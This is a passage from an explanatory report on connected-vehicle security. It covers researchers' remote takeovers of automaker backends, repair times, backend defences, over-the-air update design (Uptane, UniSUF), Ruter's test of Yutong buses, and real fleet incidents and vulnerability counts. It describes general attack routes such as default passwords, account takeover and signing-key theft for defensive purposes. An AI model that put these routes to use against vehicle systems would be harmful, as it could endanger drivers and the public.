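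The researchers took over one test account and used it to unlock a test car, start and stop the engine, and lock the doors while the owner stood beside the car. They sent commands only to cars that they owned or whose owners had agreed. The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026) reports that an owner would have noticed little, because the takeover did not log the owner out of the app and an intruder could redirect the alerts to another phone.

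Both companies repaired the US systems about two hours after the report and replaced the passwords and keys that the intrusion had exposed. Shah also examined the brands' Australian systems, as he describes in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (2026). He first found an employee tool that could look up customers, add a second user to an account and switch features on, but could not control a car. He and Curry needed two more weeks of work on the identity system to gain that control. Together, the findings covered cars in Australia, the United States and Canada, but Shah and Curry tested the US method from start to finish only on US accounts and vehicles.

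Published accounts differ on some of the dates. Shah and Curry place the US work in early 2026, and The Hacker News places it in February. Shah writes that he and Curry looked at the automaker's systems in July, which Mascellino takes to be the date of the Australian work alone. If Mascellino is right, the companies fixed a similar flaw in the United States within hours, but the brands' Australian servers were still vulnerable about five months later. No public account reports whether or when the companies fixed the Australian servers.

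### How long the flaws stayed open

The table gives the time each company took after receiving the report, where that is public. The figures come from the researchers, except Kia's, which comes from SecurityWeek.

| System | From report to fix | Known use by anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Reviver licence plates (2022) | Under 24 hours | Not stated |
| Kia (2024) | About two months | None, according to Kia |
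| Subaru (2024) | About 16 hours | None, according to Curry |
| Zveare's dealer portal (2025) | About a week | None reported |
| Two brands, US systems (2026) | About two hours | None reported |
| Same brands, Australian systems (2026) | No date given | None reported |

These repairs were far quicker than the two-year Jeep recall. A flaw in a company's central server exposes the whole fleet, but the company can fix it for every car at once, without asking owners to do anything.

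These repair times count only from the day the researchers reported each flaw. Anyone who had found a flaw earlier could have used it before then, and the published accounts rarely establish how long a flaw had existed. Kia's customers remained exposed for about two months after the report while the company worked on a fix.

It is also hard to be sure that nobody else got in. Kia told the researchers it had confirmed that there was no malicious use, and Curry says the same about Subaru, but neither has published how anyone checked. For the two brands in 2026, Mascellino notes that the researchers do not say whether they looked for signs of earlier use. Anyone searching the logs would have to tell an intruder apart from the staff whose access the intruder had used. Curry says that "the whole thing relies on trust" and that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of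 a car in California without setting off an alarm, since that is an ordinary part of the job.

The published cases also leave out most failures, because researchers seldom write about the months in which they found nothing. Shah and Curry, for example, mention only in passing that until 2026 they had never found a way to control cars from either of the two brands. The cases therefore cannot show what share of backends are weak, but over about four years a few people, working part-time with ordinary web-testing skills, repeatedly gained the ability to send remote commands to very large fleets.

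### What an intruder could do with the commands

The commands available to an intruder were nearly the same in each case. An intruder could locate a car, lock or unlock it, start or stop its engine, sound its horn and flash its lights. Kia's commands also covered cameras on some models, and Spireon's covered the starter. The quality of a company's security made little difference to the list, since an intruder can send only the commands that the company built.

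"Engine stop", which sounds the most dangerous of these, normally lets a customer use an app to switch off an engine they have started remotely, for example to warm the car up. Shah and Curry used it that way, on a stationary car. None of the researchers reports stopping the engine of a car that somebody was driving. Remote start only runs the engine of a parked car, which usually will not move off until someone with a key is inside.

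These commands are most useful for theft and stalking. A thief could choose a car by its licence plate and unlock it, and a violent former partner could see a year of someone's movements. Such crimes could seriously harm or even kill individuals, but they are not mass-casualty attacks.

The researchers worked on one car at a time, and no one tested commands on many cars at once. The closest case is the scooter accident, in which one action affected a whole fleet. At 30 seconds per car, a single copy of the Kia tool would have needed almost a year to get through a million cars. But an attacker could run many copies at once, and a Spireon administrator did not have to take over accounts one by one. The limit would therefore have been the servers' capacity and any restrictions the company had set, neither of which outsiders know.

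The reported exception to this pattern is an audit by the Russian security company Kaspersky. In 2025, Kaspersky said it had found a way to reach one manufacturer's connected cars from internet-facing systems, and that an attacker could have forced gear changes or switched off the engine while a car was moving. It did not name the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot check the result or tell which cars were affected. It also did not report a trial on many moving cars.

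If Kaspersky's account is accurate, the audit found a way to access driving functions across a manufacturer's connected cars. The other research had not combined control over driving with access to a fleet. Curry and Zveare reached whole fleets but did not influence how the cars moved, while Valasek and Miller cut the Jeep's transmission on the highway but controlled only one car. The audit did not show whether the servers would have carried such an attack to thousands of cars within minutes, or how drivers would have coped. One case with so few public details is reason to doubt that the limit on remote commands always holds, but it cannot show how often the limit fails.

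### Defences on the backend

The limit described above is partly by design and partly luck in what each company chose to offer. Several defences make it less dependent on luck, and the published cases give some idea of what each defence would have prevented.

**Identity and access checks.** Most of these intrusions succeeded because a server did not properly check who was making a request or what that person was allowed to do. Zveare similarly said that if a company gets authentication wrong, "everything just falls down". Hyundai's servers should have required proof that the person controlled the email address, and Kia's should have rejected a customer who claimed to be a dealer. At Subaru, a second login check enforced on the server would have kept the researchers out even after they changed an employee's password.

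A company can also require someone inside the car to approve each new user, for instance by pressing a button on the screen. That would have blocked the additions to accounts at Kia and Subaru, and the pairing that Zveare described. It would not have helped against Shah and Curry in 2026, because they took over accounts that already had approval. Stronger customer passwords do not help much either once an intruder controls the login server. The useful step there was to remove the console or protect it, as described in ForgeRock's guide. In Australia, the automaker had put a lot of work into filters that blocked suspicious requests from outside. Shah writes that the filters delayed him and Curry by days but did not stop them, and he thought the company was patching over a system it should not have exposed at all.

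**Narrower rights for staff.** Curry doubts that a company can really secure a system in which so many employees have access to every customer. The company could limit each dealer to the cars it has sold or has in for service, and require an open request from the customer before an employee looks up a car. Under these rules, the employee account that the researchers took over at Subaru would have given them access to a handful of cars instead of the fleets of three countries. Service would be slower, for example when a driver breaks down far from home and the nearest dealer has no record of the car.

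**Limits on the rate of commands.** A server can limit how many commands it sends in a given time. None of the demonstrations would have reached such a limit, because each involved one or two cars, but it would matter a great deal in an attack on many. In 2026 an intruder could have acted as thousands of different customers, each sending one harmless-looking command. A limit per account would have missed all of these commands, but a limit on the total that the message system sends out would have caught them, provided that the intruder could not change it from the login server.

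Such a limit cannot be very tight, because many owners start their cars remotely on the same cold morning. An attacker who stays below the normal peak would get through. The limit therefore slows an attack and gives the company time to respond, which is most valuable where the harm depends on many vehicles failing together, as when an attacker disables starters. Few operators ever need to immobilise hundreds of vehicles in an hour, so a company could set a low limit for that command and require a second person to approve anything above it.

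As with immobilisers, a limit that the car itself enforces, such as blocking a command to stop the engine at speed, still holds after an intruder has taken over the servers. The researchers unlocked and started parked cars, which such a limit would not have prevented.

It also matters where in the car the check takes place, because an intruder who replaces the telematics unit's software can remove any check that unit performs. The check is much harder to remove if the gateway or the engine and transmission controllers perform it, much as most of the Jeep's control units ignored diagnostic requests above low speeds. Too little is public about the car in Kaspersky's audit to say whether it had such a check, or where. The carmaker's safeguards may not apply at all to devices like Spireon's, which are added to a finished vehicle, because they can interrupt the starter directly.

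**Monitoring and alerts.** In the Kia, Subaru and 2026 cases, owners would have had little or no warning of the intrusion. A message on the car's screen would be harder to divert than one sent to a phone, and a company that changes an account's email address can notify the old address too. Either message would have alerted an owner that the account had been taken over, though probably not before the doors opened. The company can also use software to look for patterns that make no sense for an honest user, such as one employee opening hundreds of customers' cars in different states. Such software would have been unlikely to detect the researchers' tests, which involved very few cars. A large attack would be much easier to detect, but the benefit would depend on whether someone at the company had the authority to suspend remote commands for the whole fleet within minutes.

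## Software updates and the access that manufacturers keep

An intruder using remote commands can do only what the manufacturer built them to do, but an over-the-air update can replace the programs that carry out those commands. The update channel is the only one that manufacturers build to change software across a whole fleet. An attacker who controlled it might not need a flaw in each model's gateway, because the gateway has to let updates through, so researchers regard it as the main fleet-wide risk. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) lists hijacked vehicles and deaths among the possible results of a compromised update process. The NIS Cooperation Group counts a manipulated update among its top risks and considers that it would greatly increase the danger from a hostile supplier.

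Some manufacturers update only the touchscreen and the telematics unit remotely, while others can also change the software for the battery, brakes or steering assistance. A car can contain more than 100 control units, and many companies help update them. Sghaier and colleagues point out that outside firms stay in continuous contact with the manufacturer to deliver these updates.

### From the signing key to the control unit

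Uptane is an openly published design for vehicle updates that many in the industry treat as the de facto standard. Its designers assumed that attackers would sometimes break into a server or steal a key, so they tried to limit what an attacker would gain.

The main difficulty is where to keep the keys that sign updates. A server that chooses software for individual cars needs a key that is always online, so anyone who takes over the server can sign with it. A key kept on a device with no network connection is much harder to steal, but staff can't fetch it for each of millions of cars, or fast enough to withdraw a faulty update within minutes. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems forced manufacturers to choose between tailoring updates to each vehicle and withstanding a break-in.

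Uptane avoids this choice by using two repositories. The image repository describes all the available software, and staff sign these descriptions with offline keys. The director repository sends each vehicle instructions on which software to install, signed with online keys. A vehicle that runs the full checks accepts software only if the two repositories agree.

An update begins when the vehicle reports what software its control units are running. The director picks versions that work together and signs a list of them for that vehicle. The vehicle's main update computer downloads the list and the programs, checks the signatures, and compares each program's size and digital fingerprint (a short code computed from the file) with the signed descriptions. Attackers who control only the director can therefore choose from software the manufacturer has already approved, but they can't add their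 own. They could still hold back a security fix or choose versions that work badly together.

Each repository also divides signing among four roles, so the theft of one key need not compromise the whole system. In the Uptane standard, the Targets role signs the fingerprints that reveal any change to the software. The Snapshot role signs a list of the programs released at the same time, so an attacker can't mix files from different releases. The Timestamp role signs a statement of whether anything new is available. This statement soon expires, which limits how long an attacker can withhold a new fix from the vehicle undetected. The Root role distributes and revokes the other roles' keys, so the manufacturer can replace a stolen one. A manufacturer can also require several keys for one signature, so that one thief or disloyal employee can't approve an update alone.

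A manufacturer's signature remains valid after the software becomes outdated, so an attacker could send the vehicle an old, signed version that has a known flaw. To prevent this, the vehicle compares version numbers and refuses anything older than what it already has.

Refusing old software complicates another safeguard, the ability to return to the previous version when an update fails. Designers can keep both safeguards by letting the vehicle restore a copy it saved itself while still refusing old software from outside. The saved copy limits the damage from an update that does not install or start properly. It does little against a malicious program that starts normally, because nothing prompts the vehicle to restore the copy.

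Manufacturers also control when and where vehicles install new software. If they release an update to a small part of the fleet first and watch how those vehicles behave, they can stop before a defect reaches the rest. This could also catch malicious software that misbehaves immediately, but not software that stays inactive until a certain moment or command. The NIS Cooperation Group's experts feared that a hostile state might tamper with automated driving in this second way. Staged release also delays urgent security fixes for the vehicles updated last.

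Vehicles should install updates to driving functions only when parked, because a brake or steering controller may stop working while it receives a new program. This keeps the installation from causing a crash, but does not affect what the new program does on the next journey.

Some control units have too little computing power for all these checks, so they verify only the director's signature and rely on the main update computer for the rest. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* warns that such a unit "has no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key". If attackers stole the director's key and could also send messages on the right part of the in-vehicle network, they could get one of these units to accept a forged update even if the offline keys were safe. Uptane's later guidance lets manufacturers add checks on units powerful enough to run them. How well Uptane protects a particular car therefore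 depends partly on which checks its brake and steering controllers perform, and manufacturers seldom publish that.

### What mathematical proof can establish

Hagen and colleagues, of Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, used mathematical methods to examine a different design, the Unified Software Update Framework (UniSUF), which one of them had helped to create. UniSUF prepares a separate package for each vehicle, with encrypted instructions and keys that only that vehicle can open, so a package copied from one car is useless on another. The supplier signs the software, and the manufacturer checks the signature, encrypts the software and signs it again. The vehicle goes offline during the most critical part of the installation. The control unit stays locked until the vehicle's update system answers a cryptographic challenge.

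The researchers described UniSUF in the language of ProVerif, a program that searches for ways to defeat a security protocol. They divided the update process into 14 parts and defined what had to hold in each. ProVerif verified four requirements:

- An attacker never learns the secret keys or the contents of the software.
- Keys, instructions and software come from their rightful source, and nobody alters them on the way.
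- Material from one update cannot serve in another.
- The steps happen in the right order.

The researchers proved two more requirements by hand. No part of the system processes the same material twice in one update, and every update eventually ends, whether or not it succeeds. The automated check takes about two seconds on a laptop, so a manufacturer could easily repeat it after changing the design.

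These results come from a model with a single supplier and one control unit per vehicle, whereas real cars have many of each. The model assumes that the cryptography is unbreakable and that the car already holds a trustworthy root certificate. It also assumes that every connection is secure except the last, between the vehicle's installation software and the control unit, where the attacker can read and change messages. The proof that updates end depends on every component stopping when a time limit passes.

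The proof by Hagen and colleagues is good evidence that an attacker who can only interfere with messages would not get a false update accepted. For an attack on a manufacturer, its most important assumption is that nobody has compromised any component, so it does not cover an attacker who already controls the manufacturer's signing service. It also does not cover a check that a programmer implements wrongly, and Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that a real implementation could be insecure even though the model is sound.

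Hagen and colleagues summarise other researchers' searches for flaws in Uptane itself. Lorch and colleagues (2024) analysed it under various conditions, including the theft of several keys. They found all five vulnerabilities already known and six new ones, which the body responsible for the standard acknowledged. Kirk and colleagues (2023) turned a mathematical model of Uptane into tests on real hardware. The defences withstood the attacks in the model, but some attacks became possible if a programmer left out a check, such as the one for expiry dates. Two manufacturers that say they use Uptane could therefore have very different levels of protection.

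### When the signature is genuine

Like code signing in general, these checks can't show that the software is harmless. If a government forces a manufacturer to send harmful software, the staff can sign it with the proper keys, give it the right version number and release it through the normal servers. Vehicles would accept it like any other update. The NIS Cooperation Group's experts pointed out that manufacturers verify the content of their own updates, and the group concluded that existing measures do not adequately cover intentionally malicious updates.

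Infiltration is easier to defend against than coercion. An infiltrator acts against the company's wishes, so the company can protect itself with offline keys, multiple signatures and independent review of software changes. These measures fail if management complies with coercion, because it controls the staff and all the keys. Someone outside the company, such as the vehicles' operator or a regulator, must then be able to examine or refuse the update.

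A compromised supplier can cause the same problem for an honest carmaker, which often lacks the source code for the parts it buys. The carmaker can confirm that the software came from the supplier and test how it behaves, but it may miss a hidden function that no test triggers. The NIS Cooperation Group's top risks include coercion of companies that supply control units, sensors or cloud services, and a backdoor in an open-source library that many vehicles use. Such a backdoor could be present without any company in the supply chain knowing about it.

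The group thinks a manufacturer is unlikely to abuse its access, because doing so would damage its reputation and have legal consequences. It is less confident that these risks would deter a company that a government or military can pressure. In 2022, a tractor manufacturer remotely disabled machines stolen during the war in Ukraine. The same access would work on tractors that had not been stolen.

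### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, organised the best-known test of a manufacturer's access. In summer 2025 it had two electric buses driven into a disused mine at Sandvika, west of Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals, Fortune (2025) reports. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL. The project, which Bus-News identifies as "Lion Cage", examined whether the buses could send images to outsiders and whether anyone could influence them remotely.

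According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the cameras had no internet connection, so they could not transmit images. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates. Yutong had direct access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics over the mobile network, using a Romanian SIM card. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, and Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable.

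The specialists also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The provider fixed them after receiving the report. Such flaws matter because an outsider might exploit them without the manufacturer's help. Ruter does not describe the vulnerabilities or say whether they would have let someone send software to a bus.

Some later accounts state the main finding more definitely than Ruter did. Fortune writes that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off, and the NIS Cooperation Group refers to an undisclosed function for stopping them. Ruter describes a way Yutong could stop a bus, but does not report that anyone used it. ScandAsia adds that Yutong has legitimate access to the battery and power systems for maintenance.

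Yutong rejected the allegations in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company says remote control is "technically impossible" because the telematics unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or brakes. It also says updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, displays and diagnostics.

Ruter and Yutong are partly arguing about different things, since Ruter did not claim that Yutong could steer a bus. They do conflict over the power supply, because an electric bus that loses battery power also loses propulsion. Even if no cable joins the telematics unit to the motor, a route could exist through the battery's control system, and Yutong did not address this in its reported reply. A policy of updating only comfort functions also does not show that the link could not carry other software. An independent test of whether someone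 could stop a bus through the link, with and without the operator's approval, would settle most of the dispute.

Yutong is one of Europe's largest suppliers of electric buses, according to ScandAsia. If the access Ruter found exists on all of Yutong's connected buses, the company could in principle stop many of them at about the same time. But Ruter's test found no remote control of steering or braking, and stopping a bus would usually strand its passengers rather than injure them.

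The Norwegian transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) is more concerned about buses being unavailable in a crisis. Its consultation paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), mentions evacuating civilians and transporting military personnel. The ministry warns that a digital attack on one supplier could disable a significant part of the national bus fleet. It considers Chinese actors unlikely to attack their own country's vehicle brands, but does not rule out attacks on Norwegian buses, wherever they were made.

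### Who controls the link

Ruter responded by developing firewalls to keep control of the buses local and tightening its requirements for future purchases. It also began introducing a delay on incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached a bus. It thought the Yutong bus would be easy to isolate because its systems were only loosely integrated, with a single route between the outside world and the critical functions. Ruter compared the functionality of current buses to that of a car from 2016, and wanted protections in place before more integrated models arrived.

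Isolation has since come to look harder. In September, Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) responded in *ITS Norway mener* to claims that operators could solve the problem by removing the SIM card. Tjomsland belongs to the Lion Cage project. They explain that the 2025 test never demonstrated this and led only to a suggestion that operators could isolate the whole communication module. Signals can also enter through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite receivers, and a manufacturer could hide an electronic SIM on a chip. Tests of possible measures were due that autumn, but they already expected the solution to be more complicated than removing a card. The ministry had written in August that it knew too little to judge whether technical changes to the vehicles would be feasible or useful.

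An operator that delays an update for a week might hear of problems elsewhere, but it would still depend on the manufacturer's description of what the update contains. Breivik and Tjomsland note that the manufacturer controls and encrypts the update process and holds the rights to the software, so outsiders cannot freely inspect it. Encryption like UniSUF's, which keeps the software secret from thieves and spies, can also keep it secret from the vehicle's owner. To inspect the software properly, the operator or an independent body would need the manufacturer to share it, and would then have to confirm that the bus was running the version it had examined.

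Someone has to connect to the VDL bus physically to change its software, so attackers can't tamper with its updates remotely. This makes it much harder to alter a whole fleet at once, but it also means security fixes take longer to install. The slow repair of the Jeeps showed how long a fleet can remain unpatched without remote updates. An operator that isolates its buses faces some of the same delay, unless it can still let approved updates through.

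Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, plans to tighten its security after the Norwegian test (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026, *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*). Mercedes also offers over-the-air updates on its new eIntouro bus, according to Sustainable Bus, and the Norwegian ministry regards direct access by the manufacturer as a potential weakness of all modern buses. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, raises the same concern about cars, citing Tesla's "Summon", which lets owners move their cars remotely. Vehicles usually have no remote driving commands. Summon is a deliberate exception, but its existence does not show that anyone could misuse it across a fleet.

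### The public record

No malicious update to a whole vehicle fleet is publicly known. The real incidents that the NIS Cooperation Group found in vehicle backends mainly involved stolen or accidentally exposed data. Faulty updates from manufacturers have caused trouble for drivers, but those were mistakes.

This record is fairly good evidence that nobody has used an update to cause crashes on a large scale, since manufacturers have updated cars remotely for more than a decade and many simultaneous crashes would be hard to hide. It is weaker evidence that no vehicle contains dormant malicious software. The NIS Cooperation Group warns that an attacker could use ordinary updates to avoid immediate detection, and few people outside the manufacturers can examine the updates.

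Signed malicious updates have reached customers in other industries. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had hidden a backdoor in updates from SolarWinds, an American company that makes network management software. The company had signed the updates and sent them to thousands of customers without knowing about the backdoor.

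## What has happened to fleets in use

Attackers have stopped vehicles on the road without altering the maker's software. In the public cases, they used a password that still worked or disabled a company's servers, and most of the affected vehicles were parked. Accidental faults have also stopped vehicles, sometimes in traffic, and give some idea of how one fault can spread through a fleet.

### Deliberate interference

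In early 2010, according to police in Austin, Texas, a 20-year-old man disabled the starters and set off the horns of more than 100 cars sold by a dealership. Police said he had lost his job there and used a former colleague's password. The dealership fitted cars with GPS devices so that it could disable them if buyers fell behind on payments. CBS News' *Did Internet Hacker Disable 100 Cars?* reports that staff noticed strange changes to their records in mid-February. When customers called about cars that would not start, the dealership suspected mechanical faults. Owners missed work and paid for tow trucks, but there were no reports of injuries.

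According to Engadget, the dealership reset the system's passwords, and police traced the access to the man's computer and arrested him in March. The password had given him the same commands the dealership used, so he hadn't needed to exploit a vulnerability. The dealership took some time to realise that its cars were failing for a common reason, even though it had sold all of them and they were in one area. A larger company whose customers call many different garages might take longer.

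The farm machines stolen in 2022 are a different kind of case because whoever disabled them was acting for the rightful owner. Russian soldiers reportedly took 27 machines from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved them 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, where the combine harvesters would not start. The reports do not identify who locked them (The Drive, 2022). Many people credit the manufacturer, but Farm Equipment (2022) credits the dealer, Agrotek. The account came from CNN, which relied on one unnamed local source, although DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) adds that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad also said machines had been remotely locked. It is unclear how many of the 27 could be locked this way. If the account is right, immobilisation worked across a border and in wartime, on machines that were already switched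 off.

The most serious recent attack was on Delta, a Russian company that provides alarm systems for homes, businesses and vehicles. Its servers went down on 26 January 2026. Owners could not unlock their cars or silence their alarms, and some could not start their engines. *Cyberattack cripples cars across Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026) cites local media reports that some engines also jammed while people were driving. If those reports are accurate, this is a rare public case in which an attack on a company's servers affected the engines of ordinary customers' cars while they were moving.

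The evidence that moving cars were affected is thin, though. It comes from drivers' complaints, and nobody has published a technical examination of an affected car or a reliable count of affected cars. The Record's *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted* reports that Delta blamed an unspecified hostile foreign state and acknowledged temporary disruptions to some services. It is unclear whether the attackers sent any commands to cars. *Control Plane Under Attack* (Levi, 2026) describes an unnamed Russian provider whose case matches Delta's, and treats the locked cars as a consequence of the outage. If so, the attackers may only have wanted to damage the company, and the alarms failed because they could no longer reach its servers. There were no confirmed injuries.

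Something similar happened in the United States two months later. Intoxalock, an Iowa company, makes breath-testing devices that courts require some people convicted of drink-driving to have in their cars. The car will not start unless the driver passes the test, and a service centre has to recalibrate the device regularly. After a cyberattack on 14 March 2026, Intoxalock could not complete calibrations, and customers who were due for one could not start their cars. Mugglehead's *Iowa breathalyzer company gets systems back online after 8-day cyberattack outage* reports that the company restored its systems on 22 March.

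Mugglehead also writes that roughly 150,000 drivers in 46 states could not start their vehicles, but that is about how many people have the device, and most of them were not due for calibration that week. Some drivers in Connecticut must have the device calibrated every 25 to 30 days (CT Mirror, 2026). If all 150,000 customers had the same interval, between 40,000 and 48,000 would have come due during the eight days, and fewer would have been stranded if the company or the authorities allowed extensions. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) puts the number at thousands, which is more plausible than 150,000.

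Intoxalock itself had paused some of its systems as a precaution after the attack. Companies often do this to stop an intruder from getting further, and it is usually sensible, but here customers' vehicles depended on the paused systems. A company that plans to shut down its servers in an emergency needs to know what its customers' vehicles will do without them.

Attackers can also misuse a fleet that has human drivers. In September 2022, attackers placed false orders that sent dozens of Yandex taxis to the same part of Moscow and caused a traffic jam of about 40 minutes. They had no access to the cars, and the drivers simply followed the app's directions.

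### Faults that stopped vehicles

Hundreds of Porsches in Russia stopped working in late November 2025. Each had a factory-fitted security system that tracks the car by satellite if it is stolen. When the system lost its connection, it could immobilise the car by cutting off its fuel. Drivers in Moscow, Krasnodar and other cities reported sudden engine shutdowns, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025) found no confirmed evidence of a deliberate attack. Dealers and owners got the cars running again one at a time by resetting, disabling or removing the security system.

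When an anti-theft system loses contact with its servers, it must either immobilise the car or leave it usable. Leaving it usable lets a thief defeat the system with a jammer, but immobilising it means that an ordinary network fault, or an attacker who takes the servers down, can strand every car that uses the system. Most of a car's connected functions do not involve this choice. When Bitsikas and colleagues cut two Teslas off from their servers, the cars lost remote services but could still be driven.

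The effects of a faulty update are closer to what researchers fear from a malicious one. In October 2025, Stellantis, Jeep's parent company, sent an over-the-air update to Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Some owners who installed it reported that their cars lost power while they were driving, in a few cases on highways. Stellantis withdrew the update, warned owners who had already installed it not to use the hybrid and electric modes, and sent out a corrected version within days. There is no reliable public count of the vehicles that lost power, and no injuries were confirmed.

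The update installed normally, and the cars lost power later, while being driven. Rules that allow installation only in a parked car therefore did not protect these drivers, and neither did code signing, because the software was genuine. The case confirms that a carmaker's ordinary update process can interfere with propulsion in customers' moving cars, which no public test on a fleet had shown. The cars lost power at different times because their owners had installed the update and set off at different times. An attacker could try to write software that makes them lose power at the same moment.

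Other faulty updates have had milder effects. In November 2023, the electric vehicle maker Rivian sent customers an update with the wrong security certificates, which left many of their vehicles with blank screens. The vehicles could still be driven. Because the fault appeared at once, Rivian could halt the staged release before it reached most of the fleet.

Driverless taxis have a different weakness, because they normally respond to trouble by stopping. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road or at junctions. Waymo said its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. So many cars asked at once that the replies were delayed. The company suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day. In Wuhan, China,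 around a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on the roads at the end of March 2026, some with passengers inside. Police blamed a system malfunction and reported no injuries.

In both cities, a weakness shared by the fleet's vehicles stopped many of them within a short time, although the cause in San Francisco was outside the fleet. Human drivers would each have responded to the dead traffic lights independently, some well and some badly. A stopped taxi is much less dangerous than one that is out of control, but many stopped taxis can block streets that ambulances and fire engines need. Neither stoppage lasted long enough to test how a city would cope with blocked emergency routes.

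### Ransomware and stolen data

Most crime against the car industry targets money or data, and much of it resembles crime in other industries. In June 2024, criminals attacked CDK Global, an American company whose software runs sales and servicing at car dealerships. The attack disrupted 15,000 dealerships for nearly three weeks, and AutoConnectedCar's *Cyber Attacks on Autos Rises More than Tripled in 2024* (2025) gives an estimated loss of $1.02 billion. Dealers had trouble selling and repairing cars, but the attack did not interfere with cars customers already owned.

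The attack on Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025 was larger. The company closed its factories for weeks, and The CyberWire (2026) reports that wholesale volumes in the last quarter of the year fell 43.3 per cent from a year earlier, to 59,200 vehicles. US tariffs and the end of older Jaguar models also contributed to that fall. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) puts the cost of the attack at $2.5 billion. A loose group of cybercriminals first claimed responsibility, but investigators now suspect Russian involvement.

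These intruders had enough access to shut down a major carmaker's production, but there is no public report that they tried to send anything to its cars, and it is not known whether they could have. Office and factory systems are usually separate from the backend for connected vehicles, though a company under such an attack may not be sure how separate they are.

Data leaks involve the vehicle backend more directly. In December 2024 it emerged that location records and contact details for about 800,000 electric cars from Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Škoda had been openly accessible on the internet for several months. According to gHale, the flaw was in the cloud service that received the cars' data. A group of ethical hackers reported it after a tip from a whistleblower, and the company fixed it. No one is known to have misused it before the fix. The leak exposed where and when people had driven,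 but it did not provide a way to send commands to the cars.

### Whether anyone has died

No public authority has attributed a death to a remote attack on a vehicle. People most often raise the case of Michael Hastings, an American journalist who died in 2013 when his car hit a tree in Los Angeles. Richard Clarke, a former White House security adviser, said the crash was consistent with a cyberattack on the car. Police found no sign of foul play, and nobody has published technical evidence of an attack.

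Indirect deaths are much easier to miss. If a person dies because an ambulance would not start, the death certificate will give the illness as the cause. Criminals attacked a London pathology provider with ransomware in June 2024, and a year passed before the hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. Nobody appears to have done a similar study of the people stranded by the Delta and Intoxalock attacks. Those attacks may well have harmed no one, but the absence of reported deaths is weaker evidence for this than it would be for crashes, which police and insurers routinely investigate.

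### Counting flaws

Counts of vulnerabilities show where researchers are finding weaknesses. The most careful recent count is a Gothenburg and Chalmers study of 413 flaws from 2022 to 2024, published in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026. It uses records from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue, checked against other security sources. It sorts the flaws by the kind of software affected, their severity and the stage of development at which each arose.

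External applications, meaning apps, websites and cloud services, accounted for 36.2 per cent of the flaws, chip systems and embedded software for 23.5 per cent, and telematics for 14.8 per cent, according to Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*. The largest group of flaws arose during coding, and the next largest during design. The share of external software was higher than in a study of flaws from 2010 to 2019. It was still higher when the newer records were sorted by the older study's method, so the rise is unlikely to be just a result of new categories.

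*Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the 413 flaws were rated high severity. A severity rating describes how bad a flaw could be for the software containing it, so a highly rated flaw could allow the theft of a customer database or control of a vehicle. The article also reports that a scan of 20 open-source projects used in automotive software identified 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made code). A car that uses this software may not contain the vulnerable version of a library or use the flawed part of it.

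Attackers are known to have used few of these flaws. The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws includes 17 automotive-relevant vulnerabilities from the period, or about 4 per cent if all 17 are among the 413. The catalogue covers exploitation anywhere, so some or all of the 17 may have been exploited only in other devices, such as phones and servers, that use the same chips and libraries. But it omits attacks that went unnoticed or unreported.

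*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) places an even larger share of flaws outside the vehicle (321, or 49.5 per cent of its total). Of these, 245 were in cloud platforms, and most of the rest were in apps. The paper cites other studies in which a connected vehicle communicated with an average of 5.1 cloud platforms, so a carmaker that secures its own servers may still depend on several others. The study itself found that some apps tied commands to a car only by its identification number, the same mistake that Curry's group found at Honda and Nissan.

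The totals are a poor measure of danger because they depend heavily on what each study includes. In an earlier paper, Basu and Staron (2025), who also co-wrote the Gothenburg study, counted 1,663 flaws between 2018 and September 2024. That is about 20 a month, compared with 12 or 13 a month in the later study. The difference is more likely to come from what they counted as automotive than from a real improvement. PCA Cyber Security, which sells vehicle security services, counted 345 flaws in the second quarter of 2026, or 115 a month. Mitchell (2026), in *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities more than double in Q2*, reports that 161 of these were high severity, up from 75 in the first quarter. PCA's definition of high severity includes access to personal data and threats to drivers' privacy as well as control of major vehicle functions.

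### Counting incidents

Upstream, which sells security monitoring for connected vehicles, publishes the best-known count of incidents. It found 494 publicly reported incidents in 2025, up from 409 the year before (Upstream, 2026). The company has a commercial interest in a high count, and it counts incidents across "automotive and smart mobility", which includes suppliers, dealers' software, chargers and fleet management systems as well as vehicles.

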